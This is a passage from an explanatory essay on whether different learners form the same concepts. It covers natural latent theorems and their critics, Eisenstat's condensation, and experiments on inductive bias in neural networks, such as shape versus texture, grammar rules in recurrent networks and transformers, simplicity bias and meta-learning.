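The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. Averaged over possible biases, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough check gives about the same figure, since a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and the median is therefore uncertain only for coins within about 0.03 of fair. These coins make up about 6 percent of the possibilities, and the uncertainty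 for each is roughly one bit.

By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, which is twice 0.058. Because Carol calculated the median from the first batch, its redundancy error for that batch is zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise.

Neither variable is quite natural. The median doesn't mediate, since batches with 510 and 900 heads have the same median but lead us to expect very different second batches. The exact bias isn't redundant, because no finite number of flips determines it. Rounding the bias helps, but coarser rounding weakens mediation and finer rounding weakens redundancy.

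The choice of observables also matters. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as the two observables, because 500 rolls reveal a good deal about the bias and a single roll reveals very little.

Sometimes no good natural latent exists. Suppose two witnesses each answer yes or no, each answer is equally common, and they disagree one time in ten. All four combinations of answers occur, so only a constant can be calculated exactly from each witness's answer separately. A constant leaves all 0.53 bits of their shared information unexplained. The first witness's answer mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error is 0.47 bits out of one.

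An earlier version of the theory allowed for imprecision by weakening redundancy. A latent variable could remain uncertain after both observables were known, as long as either observable alone gave as much information about it as the two together. Wentworth and Lorell dropped these "stochastic" natural latents from the main account because their guarantees were less satisfying. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes Harwood's work with Jeremy Gillen towards showing that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is almost as good. A previous proof contained an invalid step, but a new proof appeared a year later.

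### Rare events and noisy pixels

Redundancy is different from frequency, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two cameras at opposite ends of a town each take a picture at noon. A total solar eclipse is extremely rare in any one place, but when it comes it is highly redundant, because both pictures show it, as do the thermometers, the streetlights and the behaviour of the birds. The random electrical noise in one pixel of one camera affects every picture that camera takes, but it is not redundant, because nothing else in the town reveals what it was.

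A learner therefore can't reduce its loss on the noise by finding a better concept, however many pictures it sees, but it could reduce its loss on eclipses with a single variable that predicts many things at once. This supports the defender of natural abstraction, because a concept can be rare and still be natural.

But rarity comes back in through the size of the errors, which are averages over the whole distribution. A variable that is true in a fraction p of cases has entropy

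$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| How often the variable is true | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| One case in 2 | 1 |
| One case in 10 | 0.47 |
| One case in 100 | 0.081 |
| One case in 1,000 | 0.0114 |
| One case in a million | 0.00002 |

Suppose an eclipse occurs at one noon in a thousand, and the theorem bounds Alice's remaining uncertainty, given Bob's latent variable, at 0.12 bits, as it did for Carol's coin. The uncertainty was only 0.0114 bits to begin with, so the bound would hold even if Bob's variable were a constant that carried no information. A bound of 0.12 bits guarantees nothing about any yes-or-no variable that is true less often than about once in 61 cases.

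Bob's latent variable can also ignore eclipses and still pass as a good mediator under a 0.02-bit limit on mediation error. If it captures everything else the two cameras share, leaving out eclipses adds at most 0.0114 bits to that error.

Smaller errors make the bound useful again. If each camera misses one eclipse in a hundred and never gives a false alarm, its redundancy error is about 0.00018 bits. With a perfect mediator, the bound is 0.00036 bits, so Bob's variable must contain about 97 percent of the information about eclipses. If each camera also gives a false alarm on one ordinary day in a thousand, the bound rises to about 0.0043 bits, which is more than a third of the total.

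Mediation is much harder to achieve at this scale because the mediation error covers everything the two cameras have in common, including clouds, seasons and passing flocks of birds. For the guarantee about eclipses to be useful, Bob has to explain all of it to within a few thousandths of a bit.

### Looking only at the relevant cases

The alternative is to apply the theorem to a smaller set of cases. Suppose the first camera's sky is dark on one noon in 500, half the time because of an eclipse and half because of a violent storm. Among these dark noons alone, the uncertainty about whether there is an eclipse is one bit. A bound of 0.12 bits then means the best guess from Bob's latent variable is wrong on at most 6 percent of them.

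This requires Alice and Bob to agree about the dark noons in particular. If their predictions match exactly on all days, they also match on those. If they match only approximately, the whole disagreement may be concentrated there. For a set S of observable cases with frequency q,

$$D\bigl(P_A(X\mid S)\,\|\,P_B(X\mid S)\bigr)\le\frac{1}{q}\,D\bigl(P_A(X)\,\|\,P_B(X)\bigr).$$

An average divergence of only 0.001 bits over all days still allows half a bit of divergence on each dark noon. Removing that disagreement takes more examples of dark noons, by the same arithmetic as for the bonsais.

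Bob's variable must also mediate within the smaller set, and a careless selection can prevent that. Suppose the agents keep only the days when at least one camera shows a dark sky. If one camera's picture is bright, the other's must then be dark, and the selection created this connection. The agents can avoid this by using only one camera to choose the days.

Alice and Bob must also both be able to pick out the relevant cases. This is easy with dark skies, which anyone can recognise without a concept of an eclipse. It is harder when recognising the cases requires the concept whose translation is in doubt. It is impossible for the banana plant, because q is zero and there are no cases to select.

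### Choice of variables, encodings and missing support

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in 2023, two years before these theorems, and some of it no longer applies. They objected that the results available then described infinite limits, such as the information that survives an endless chain of intermediate systems. The rotation of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about unlimited distance would miss that rotation. Other critics pointed out that one of the results required infinitely many variables. Wentworth agreed that finite cases were the right target and later conceded that they were harder than expected. The 2025 theorems need only two observables and have explicit error terms.

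Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't resolve the objection about the choice of variables, because they assume that the agents agree on X₁ and X₂. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, each reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then that redundancy disappears. Wentworth answered that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions of the world over others, and that no agent would naturally use variables that mix five distant patches of space. Jenner replied that centres of mass are perfectly reasonable variables.

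Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that a variable can contain information without making it usable. If Bob stores a natural latent under encryption that is practically impossible to reverse, his variable still determines Alice's, but nobody could carry out the translation. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism. It applies to the 2025 theorems too, since entropy doesn't measure how long a calculation takes.

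Even when the encoding is simple, the theorems also don't determine which concepts make up a natural latent. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals both the gear's velocity and its temperature, so a natural latent over two patches could consist of those two numbers or of their product and ratio. The theorems treat the two pairs as equivalent, so they can't rule out mixtures like those of wood and height.

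Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that the theorems of the time gave little support to the main claims of natural abstraction. No result showed that the summaries are small, that they form a discrete set, or that actual minds use them. Wentworth largely agreed and withdrew one claim as too strong. The newer theorems don't fill these gaps. They show what follows if a natural latent exists, but not how many everyday concepts are natural latents.

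Some concepts clearly aren't redundant, at least over the obvious parts. You can't tell from a rug alone that it is one of three objects on a floor, so "three" isn't redundant across the objects. Nor can you tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog. Wentworth has acknowledged that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts, and has suggested looking for a looser condition, under which most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms would be enough to recognise the dog. The simplest version of this fails, because a code can spread information so that it can be recovered from any sample of that size but not even partly from any single part.

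### Agreement without a guarantee

Alice's guarantee has to cover every Bob who meets the assumptions, including one who uses X₁ as his latent variable. That Bob has hardly formed a concept. He resembles a program in *Abstractions are not Natural* that plays the game with 36 pixels using a lookup table, with a separate instruction for each pixel. The program plays perfectly without a variable for "top half". Someone reading the table could work out where the top half is, which is all the theorem would guarantee, but the program doesn't use that distinction.

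Wentworth replied under the essay that such systems are possible but inefficient. An agent could in principle simulate the world particle by particle, but that might take exponentially more computation or data. It could also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. He argued that an agent has to use natural abstractions to predict correctly without that extra computation or data. Wentworth and Lorell suggest something similar about their theorems, though they offer it as an intuition and don't prove it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that links two observables, so a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to represent it.

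Brains and neural networks both have limited capacity, so they share an inductive bias towards compact representations. If Alice can rule out Bobs whose representations use more capacity than they need, she may be able to count on agreement about variables that fail the redundancy condition. Two people who hear the witnesses disagree one time in ten will both suppose that something really happened and that witnesses make mistakes, even though no exact natural latent corresponds to that supposition. In an extreme case, two copies of one network, trained on the same data in the same order from the same starting weights, will agree on every variable, including ones that depend on noise in a single pixel.

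So the absence of a natural latent is no evidence that two particular learners disagree. But agreement from a shared bias extends only to learners with that bias, so two networks of the same design may agree on a variable that a person would never form.

The essay's other examples mostly concern the theorem's assumptions. In one, two otherwise identical systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first acquires a concept of blue. Their observables differ, so the theorem doesn't apply until the second system has some other access to colour, such as an instrument that measures wavelengths. In the pixel game, the two programs form different concepts because they have different goals. One commenter proposed putting both on the same board. Each would then need to predict the other's moves, so its rival's concepts would be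 part of its environment, and a capable enough program would learn them as well as its own.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* gives different conditions for agreement. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, so the best arrangement has shared information written down once, in a notebook tagged with exactly the questions that information helps to answer.

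Suppose visitors ask about the two words in Kirchner's example. A good library has one notebook tagged with both words, which contains the topic. It also has a separate notebook for each word, which records which of the topic's two words it was. Each of the three notebooks holds one bit, so a visitor who asks for both words reads three bits, the fewest possible. If the library stored each word in full, the visitor would read four, because both words' notebooks would include the topic.

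A condensation is *perfect* if answering any set of questions requires reading no more information than the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat proved that for any two perfect condensations of the same variables, and any set of tags, the combined contents of the notebooks with at least those tags in one library determine the combined contents of the corresponding notebooks in the other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) derives the agreement between two natural latents as a special case. Redundancy is still necessary, because in a perfect condensation each answer must be enough on its own to recover everything in the notebooks tagged with its question.

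Condensation requires both agents to meet its conditions. Bob can't meet them by storing the whole first word as his shared variable, because a visitor who asked only for the second word would have to read three bits to get a two-bit answer. In return, the agreement covers many variables at once, arranged by which parts of the world they concern. But it doesn't separate variables that concern exactly the same parts, so the gear's velocity and temperature would still go in the same notebook.

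Perfect condensations are rare, and agreement between imperfect ones is looser. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes conditions under which the variables of two nearly perfect condensations should match one to one. One is that no two variables in a condensation concern almost the same parts of the world. Without this condition, each variable in one condensation is determined by a small group of variables in the other. Similarly, two people might summarise a random walk, a path that moves up or down one step at a time at random, by recording its height at different moments. No single record in one summary matches a record in the other, but each can be approximated from a few records in the other summary. Eisenstat's worked example of a nearly perfect condensation uses biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples.

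Demski (2026) observes in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories assume the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive agreement on more abstract concepts from that. The probabilistic version of condensation has the same difficulty with rare events. If a fact is true in one case in a thousand, storing it in two notebooks instead of one adds an average of only 0.0114 bits to what is read to answer both questions. A library can therefore have an excellent score even if it organizes facts about rare events, such as eclipses, badly.

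Kirchner tested the scoring method on small language models, comparing two ways of extracting features from their internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary, while *principal component analysis* finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data built from rare yes-or-no facts, the autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. When the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, principal component analysis did better. Kirchner concludes that the score reflects how well a method's inductive bias fits the kind of structure in the data. He did not test whether two representations that both score well contain the same concepts, but he suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the features they learn.

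## Which concept a network learns when its training data fit two

Researchers can deliberately underdetermine a concept by training a network on data in which two cues predict the label equally well. They then test the network on examples where the cues disagree. Grant (2022), in *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems*, illustrates the design with the invented words "dax" and "fep". In training, the objects called dax differ from those called fep in both shape and colour. The learner then sees an object with the shape of a dax and the colour of a fep, and its answer shows which cue it used.

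Wood and height are two such cues in the forest photographs, and a banana plant, which is tall but not woody, tests which one the network learned. The result reveals the network's inductive bias only if the two cues match exactly in the training data. If colour were slightly more reliable than shape in training, for example, a network might use colour because of the data rather than its own bias.

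### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known experiment of this kind did not match its two cues, shape and texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to give photographed objects the surface of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people, for 0.3 seconds each, and to four convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either cue, people named the shape 96 percent of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22 percent of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17 to 43 percent.

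Texture is very informative in ImageNet, which may explain part of what looks like a large difference in bias between networks and people. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of an object. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 percent for the full network.

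They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a standard ResNet-50 on the results. When shape and texture conflicted, this network followed shape 81 percent of the time. Changing the data while keeping the same architecture closed most of the gap with people. The network trained on repainted pictures also reached 83 percent top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas the one trained on photographs reached 16 percent on repainted pictures.

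Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The images showed ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In one training set each shape always came in the same colour, and in another each shape always came in the same texture. To see which feature a network had learned, they trained a simple classifier, called a decoder, to identify each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, both in ResNet-50 and in an older network, AlexNet. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

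With matched cues, ResNet-50 favoured shape over texture, whereas after training on ImageNet it had favoured texture. Comparing the two results directly is risky because the experiments used different kinds of texture. Still, the reversal makes it hard to attribute the ImageNet result to a fixed preference for texture in the architecture.

The order of preference matched how accurately decoders could recover each feature from untrained networks with random weights. They recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. Training strengthened the feature that was easiest to decode at the start.

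A network can rely more on a feature that is easy to extract than on one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on 32-bit strings that contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and a hard one, which needed several. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80 percent of the time and the hard one agreed 90 percent of the time. The network's inductive bias decided which feature it favored, even though the data distinguished the two. Singular learning theory predicts this kind of result when data are scarce, and the network had only 256 training examples.

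Networks trained on easier features also ended up more alike. Hermann and Lampinen measured the correlation between two networks' internal arrangements of the same images. It was 0.62 for two networks trained separately to recognise shapes and 0.41 for two trained on the harder textures. Two untrained networks also had a correlation of 0.62, so training on texture made the networks less alike than they were at the start.

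### Two rules for asking a question

English grammar gives a simple example of two candidate concepts. To turn "the newts do see my yak" into a question, an English speaker moves "do" to the front. A learner might infer either a *linear* rule, that the first auxiliary verb moves, or a *hierarchical* rule, that the main verb's auxiliary moves. For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", and the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules, yet all of them learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate bias towards it.

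McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested recurrent networks on this problem. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal memory. All the training questions fitted both rules. In a second task, the networks put sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun.

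McCoy and colleagues varied the unit that updates the memory, using a simple unit and two more elaborate ones, the GRU and the LSTM. They also varied *attention*, which lets a network look back over the input while it writes its answer. Location-based attention selects parts of the input by their position, while content-based attention selects them by what they contain. They trained each design 100 times. The table gives the median percentage of test sentences on which some of the designs followed the hierarchical rule.

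| Network | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, content-based attention | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, no attention | 1 | 4 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78 | 0 |
| GRU, content-based attention | 17 | 0 |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5 | 0 |
| Tree-shaped GRU, correct sentence structure | 99 | 94 |
| Tree-shaped GRU, incorrect structure | 5 | 7 |

With location-based attention, the GRU scored 78 percent on questions and the LSTM scored 5 percent, though engineers often treat the two networks as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues traced part of this gap to the range of values each network can hold in memory. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to track their order. Adding the limit to the LSTM raised its score to 43 percent, and removing it from the GRU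 lowered that network's score to 54 percent.

The GRU design that scored 78 percent on one task scored zero on verb agreement, so the higher score did not come from a general concept of sentence structure. Only the tree-shaped network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The researchers had supplied the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the network's connections followed it. When they instead wrote the structure into the text as brackets, an ordinary GRU without attention scored 35 and 0 percent on the two tasks.

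These preferences did not limit what the networks could learn. When the training set included sentences that distinguished between the rules, the ordinary GRU and the tree-shaped one both learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100 percent accuracy on the first word of questions and at least 91 percent on verbs.

### The same test on transformers

When researchers later repeated the grammar test on transformers, a preference that first seemed to be a property of the architecture turned out to depend on the length of training and on the task. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reviews these studies. Studies in 2021 and 2022 concluded that transformers tend to follow the linear rule. In 2023, Murty and others found that some transformers switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after their ordinary accuracy has levelled off. In 2024, Ahuja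 and others added that the switch happens only when the training task is language modelling, which means predicting text.

Qin and colleagues found that the rule a network learns also depends on the other sentences in the training set. Their networks learned to form questions from examples that fitted both rules, and some also learned to copy statements. In some statements a clause came between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinets are here". When all the copied statements had such a clause, most of the 50 networks, each trained from a different random seed, followed the hierarchical rule on the test questions. Without any such statements, none of the 50 did. Every network scored 100 percent on ordinary questions.

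Qin and colleagues attribute this to the statements. To predict "are" after "cabinets", a network has to connect the verb with "keys", several words earlier, and representing the sentence as a tree does this more efficiently than representing it as a list of neighbouring words. The network can then use the same representation for questions.

This experiment supports the defender's reply to premise 1, that predicting one use of a concept can determine how a learner applies it elsewhere, though the uses probably have to be fairly similar. McCoy and colleagues trained one GRU on both of their tasks, with questions that clearly followed the hierarchical rule and verbs that fitted either rule. Its score on verbs rose from 4 to 17 percent, and then to 99 percent once the sentences in the two tasks had the same form. When the verbs clearly followed the hierarchical rule and the questions fitted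 either rule, training on verbs did not help with questions at all. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the improvement on verbs came from examples of agreement that happened to be in the question data, rather than from a general idea of hierarchy.

Chance has more influence on which rule a network learns when the data are mixed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 transformers in each of several settings, varying only the random seed within each. When 10 percent of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, the networks split into one group that followed the linear rule throughout and another that followed the hierarchical rule on 80 to 100 percent of test questions. Some networks learned the linear rule even when every copied statement favoured the hierarchical one.

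Deeper networks tended to apply one rule consistently, but they still differed in which rule they applied. When 90 percent of statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70 percent, and most of these networks followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored zero.

More varied data helped networks learn the hierarchical rule. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with statements that favoured this rule, networks memorised their examples when there were fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, gave unstable results with 5 to 20, and reliably adopted the rule with 50 or more.

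A random seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so these experiments don't show which of the two makes the networks differ. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jesse Dodge and others that varied the two separately in further training of pretrained language models. In that study, both contributed equally to the differences in performance. Together they can have a large effect even without mixed data. McCoy and colleagues' simple recurrent networks with content-based attention had a median score of 64 percent on questions, but individual networks' scores ranged from 17 to 90 percent.

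### Why networks tend towards simple functions

Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured features that were easy to extract, and many other experiments have found that neural networks fit their data with simple functions when they can. A common explanation was that gradient descent finds simple solutions first. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the same preference in networks that nobody had trained. They gave networks random weights, recorded the output over a grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting pattern was. One of their measures breaks the pattern into waves and takes the average frequency:

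$$C=\frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k},$$

where a_k is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A pattern with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 9 has a complexity of 3. Smooth patterns score low, and patterns that change abruptly score high.

The result depended heavily on the *activation function*, the fixed curve that each unit in a network applies to its input. The best known, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, at any depth and with weights of any size. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which random sampling almost never produces. When the activation function was a sine wave or tanh (an S-shaped curve), the functions became steeply more complex as depth and the size of the weights increased.

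Other components matter too. Layer normalisation and residual connections, both commonly used to stabilise training, push a network towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushes it towards complex ones. The number of units in each layer made no difference. Transformers contain both kinds of component, and Teney and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, tends to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

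A network needs a strong preference for simple functions because complex ones are so numerous. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. If a network learns the answers for 64 strings, there are still 2^64 functions, or about 18 billion billion, that fit them perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In a typical network, the probability that random weights produce any particular one of them falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the probability of getting some function of complexity K is

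$$P(K)\approx 2^{K}\times 2^{-K}=1,$$

up to a constant factor. The two effects cancel, and no level of complexity starts with a large advantage.

Mingard and colleagues disturbed this balance in tanh networks by drawing the starting weights from a range eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this didn't offset the number of complex ones. After training, these networks typically computed functions more complex than the intended one. With the narrower range, the most common result was typically simpler than the intended function. In ReLU networks, the range of the starting weights barely affected the bias toward simplicity.

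### How the activation function changes the concept

Teney and colleagues also showed that an activation function can determine which of two cues a trained network uses. Their images combined a handwritten digit with a band of colour, and the label was a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. They trained small networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, and multiplied the input to each activation by a constant that controls how complex the functions the network tends to learn are. Networks with a small constant relied on the colour. Performance on the digit was best with a medium constant and fell with larger ones.

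The images and labels were the same throughout, and the constant did not change the weights themselves. This experiment comes closest of all to a clean test of premise 4, because changing the network's form was enough to change the concept it learned.

What counts as simple therefore depends partly on the network. A single sine unit can produce a wave that repeats fifty times, while a ReLU network has to build it from at least a hundred straight segments. The choice of activation function affects simplicity much as the choice of programming language affects Kolmogorov complexity.

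The form of the answer matters too. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same images of digits either to choose one of ten categories or to output the digit as a number. Outputting a number was harder, although the correct answers were the same. Teney and colleagues suggest that it requires sharper transitions, which ReLU networks tend to avoid.

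They then used an outer round of training to choose the shape of the activation function, so that networks would do well on examples they had not seen. For image classification, this training started from ReLU and produced a curve almost identical to GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU already in wide use. Other shapes did better for regression and for 16 spreadsheet-style datasets. A small change in a spreadsheet, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and the new activation functions helped the networks represent these jumps.

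A defender of natural abstraction can cite the image result as support. Designers seem to have arrived at ReLU and its relatives by trial and error because those functions suited real images, so the world helped shape the bias through their choices. But trial and error selects only for performance on the data that designers test, and the spreadsheet results show that a bias suited to one kind of data can be wrong for another. Low complexity also leaves much about a network's behavior unspecified. Teney and colleagues found that networks with the same measured complexity could differ in accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

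The optimiser seems to matter less than people once thought, because untrained networks are already biased towards simplicity. The earlier comparisons support this, since SGD and random sampling found mostly the same functions. In *Neural Redshift*, starting gradient descent from a complex solution did not produce a complex result when the architecture favoured simplicity. But the optimiser's settings can still matter in some cases. McCoy and colleagues noticed that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could affect which grammar rule a network followed.

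### Giving different architectures the same bias

If much of a network's bias comes from its starting weights, choosing those weights well might make different architectures behave alike. *Meta-learning* trains a network on many small tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. In one earlier study, a network with weights found this way learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random weights needed about 20,000.

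Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: convolutional networks, LSTMs, transformers, and plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Meta-training changed slightly more than the initial weights, because it included learning how far and in which direction to adjust each weight.

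In the first task, 16 objects differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and a network had to work out a rule such as "small and striped" from a few labelled objects. With five labels, networks that started from random weights reached 64 to 73 percent accuracy, depending on the architecture and whether they saw the objects as pictures or bit strings. Meta-trained networks reached 82 to 86 percent. With fifteen labels, the accuracies of all the meta-trained networks were within about one percentage point of each other.

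Many rules fit five labelled objects, so the higher scores must come from a learned prior about which rules are likely. All four architectures could acquire such a prior. But Bencomo and colleagues compared only the scores, and networks with equal accuracy can give different answers. Two networks that each misclassify 15 percent of objects could disagree about as many as 30 percent.

Clear differences remained on handwriting, where the networks had to tell 20 unfamiliar characters apart after seeing five examples of each. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

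| Network | Random start | Meta-trained on all training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29 | 75 | 60 |
| Convolutional | 74 | 95 | 90 |
| LSTM | 8 | 26 | 11 |
| Transformer | 12 | 90 | 55 |

Meta-learning raised the transformer from 12 percent almost to the level of the convolutional network. But when the meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 percentage points and the convolutional network lost 5. The convolutional network's architecture made up for some of what the meta-training lacked, because it recognises a pen stroke in much the same way wherever it appears on the page, while a transformer has to learn this from its data.

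In the third task, networks had to infer a function that gives the remainder after division by some number. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained the networks on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. No architecture generalized to the new divisors. In every architecture, the average squared error stayed below 0.5 for the training divisors and exceeded 50 for the new ones. This happened even when the networks received a slightly noisy answer for every whole number from 0 to 99, the entire range of the test.

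The LSTM did especially badly on functions slightly different from those it was meta-trained on. Its predictions kept resembling the meta-training functions, even when the examples clearly supported a different one. When it received the numbers as bits, with an example for every number, its error was 113, compared with 22 for LSTMs that started from random weights and took ten training steps. The meta-trained LSTM took only one step, so further training might have corrected it, but the learned prior had made it worse than networks without one.

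### Whether "architectural bias" is the right name

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, although it matters more when a network must generalise far beyond the tasks it knows. But there is no general answer to how much of a network's bias comes from its architecture, because the effect of each design choice depends on the others. The range of the starting weights changed the bias of tanh networks but hardly affected ReLU networks. In the grammar experiments, switching from location-based to content-based attention made simple recurrent networks more hierarchical and GRUs less so.

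The name "architectural bias" is also misleading because architecture alone does not determine which concept a network learns. Networks with the same architecture can learn different concepts from the same data, as Zhao and colleagues' transformers did when only their seeds differed. Whether networks with different architectures learn different concepts depends on how they start and on what else they learn. "Inductive bias" is the better name for what decides between two concepts that fit the data. Architecture is one source of inductive bias, and the experiment with coloured digits shows that architecture can be decisive.

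Premise 4 needs a similar adjustment. Inductive biases differ between architectures and can lead to different concepts, but they also differ between copies of a single architecture. The evidence for a fixed difference between networks and people is weaker, at least for texture, because most of that gap disappeared when Geirhos and colleagues changed the training images.

Most of these experiments trained small networks from random starting weights on narrow data. A large language model starts a new task after training on an enormous variety of text, much of which is also in competing models' training data. Its bias on that task therefore includes a learned prior, which may be similar across models with quite different designs.

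## What large models share, and why they share it

If large models from different teams end up with much the same internal structure, the differences in inductive bias behind premise 4 may matter less in practice than the experiments on small networks suggest.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and kinds of input, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a tree and a sentence about a tree are both like shadows of the tree, and a model trained on enough photographs or enough sentences should recover the reality that produced them.

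Researchers compare two models by giving them matching items, such as a photograph and its caption. They then measure either *neighbour overlap*, which is how many of each item's nearest neighbours the models have in common, or *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, with 1 meaning full agreement.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The language models had learned only from text, yet the better they predicted text, the more the captions they represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar. The overlap reached only 0.16, against about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave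 open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why large models share representations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work well for all the tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whatever their architecture. Networks are also biased toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger with size.

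The last cause is an inductive bias. The hypothesis needs it because two models can give the same answers on all their training data and still differ internally. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, so they accept premise 3, that bias decides where data do not. But they in effect dispute premise 4 by arguing that large networks have much the same bias. The first cause is also limited, because a new task helps a learner choose between wood and height only if the task depends on the difference, as predicting which plants float would.

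Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one word. A *contrastive learner* practises telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where P(a,b) is the probability that they occur together. If snow and sledges occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8. The probabilities are the same for pictures as for words, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only words arrive at the same similarities.

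Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Longer captions brought the models closer together, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem. The argument covers only systems that are good at many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with a shortcut. Developers also often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make their models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

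### How much of the agreement survives

Some of the measured similarity comes from the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA between two unrelated networks rises by chance as the networks get wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well.

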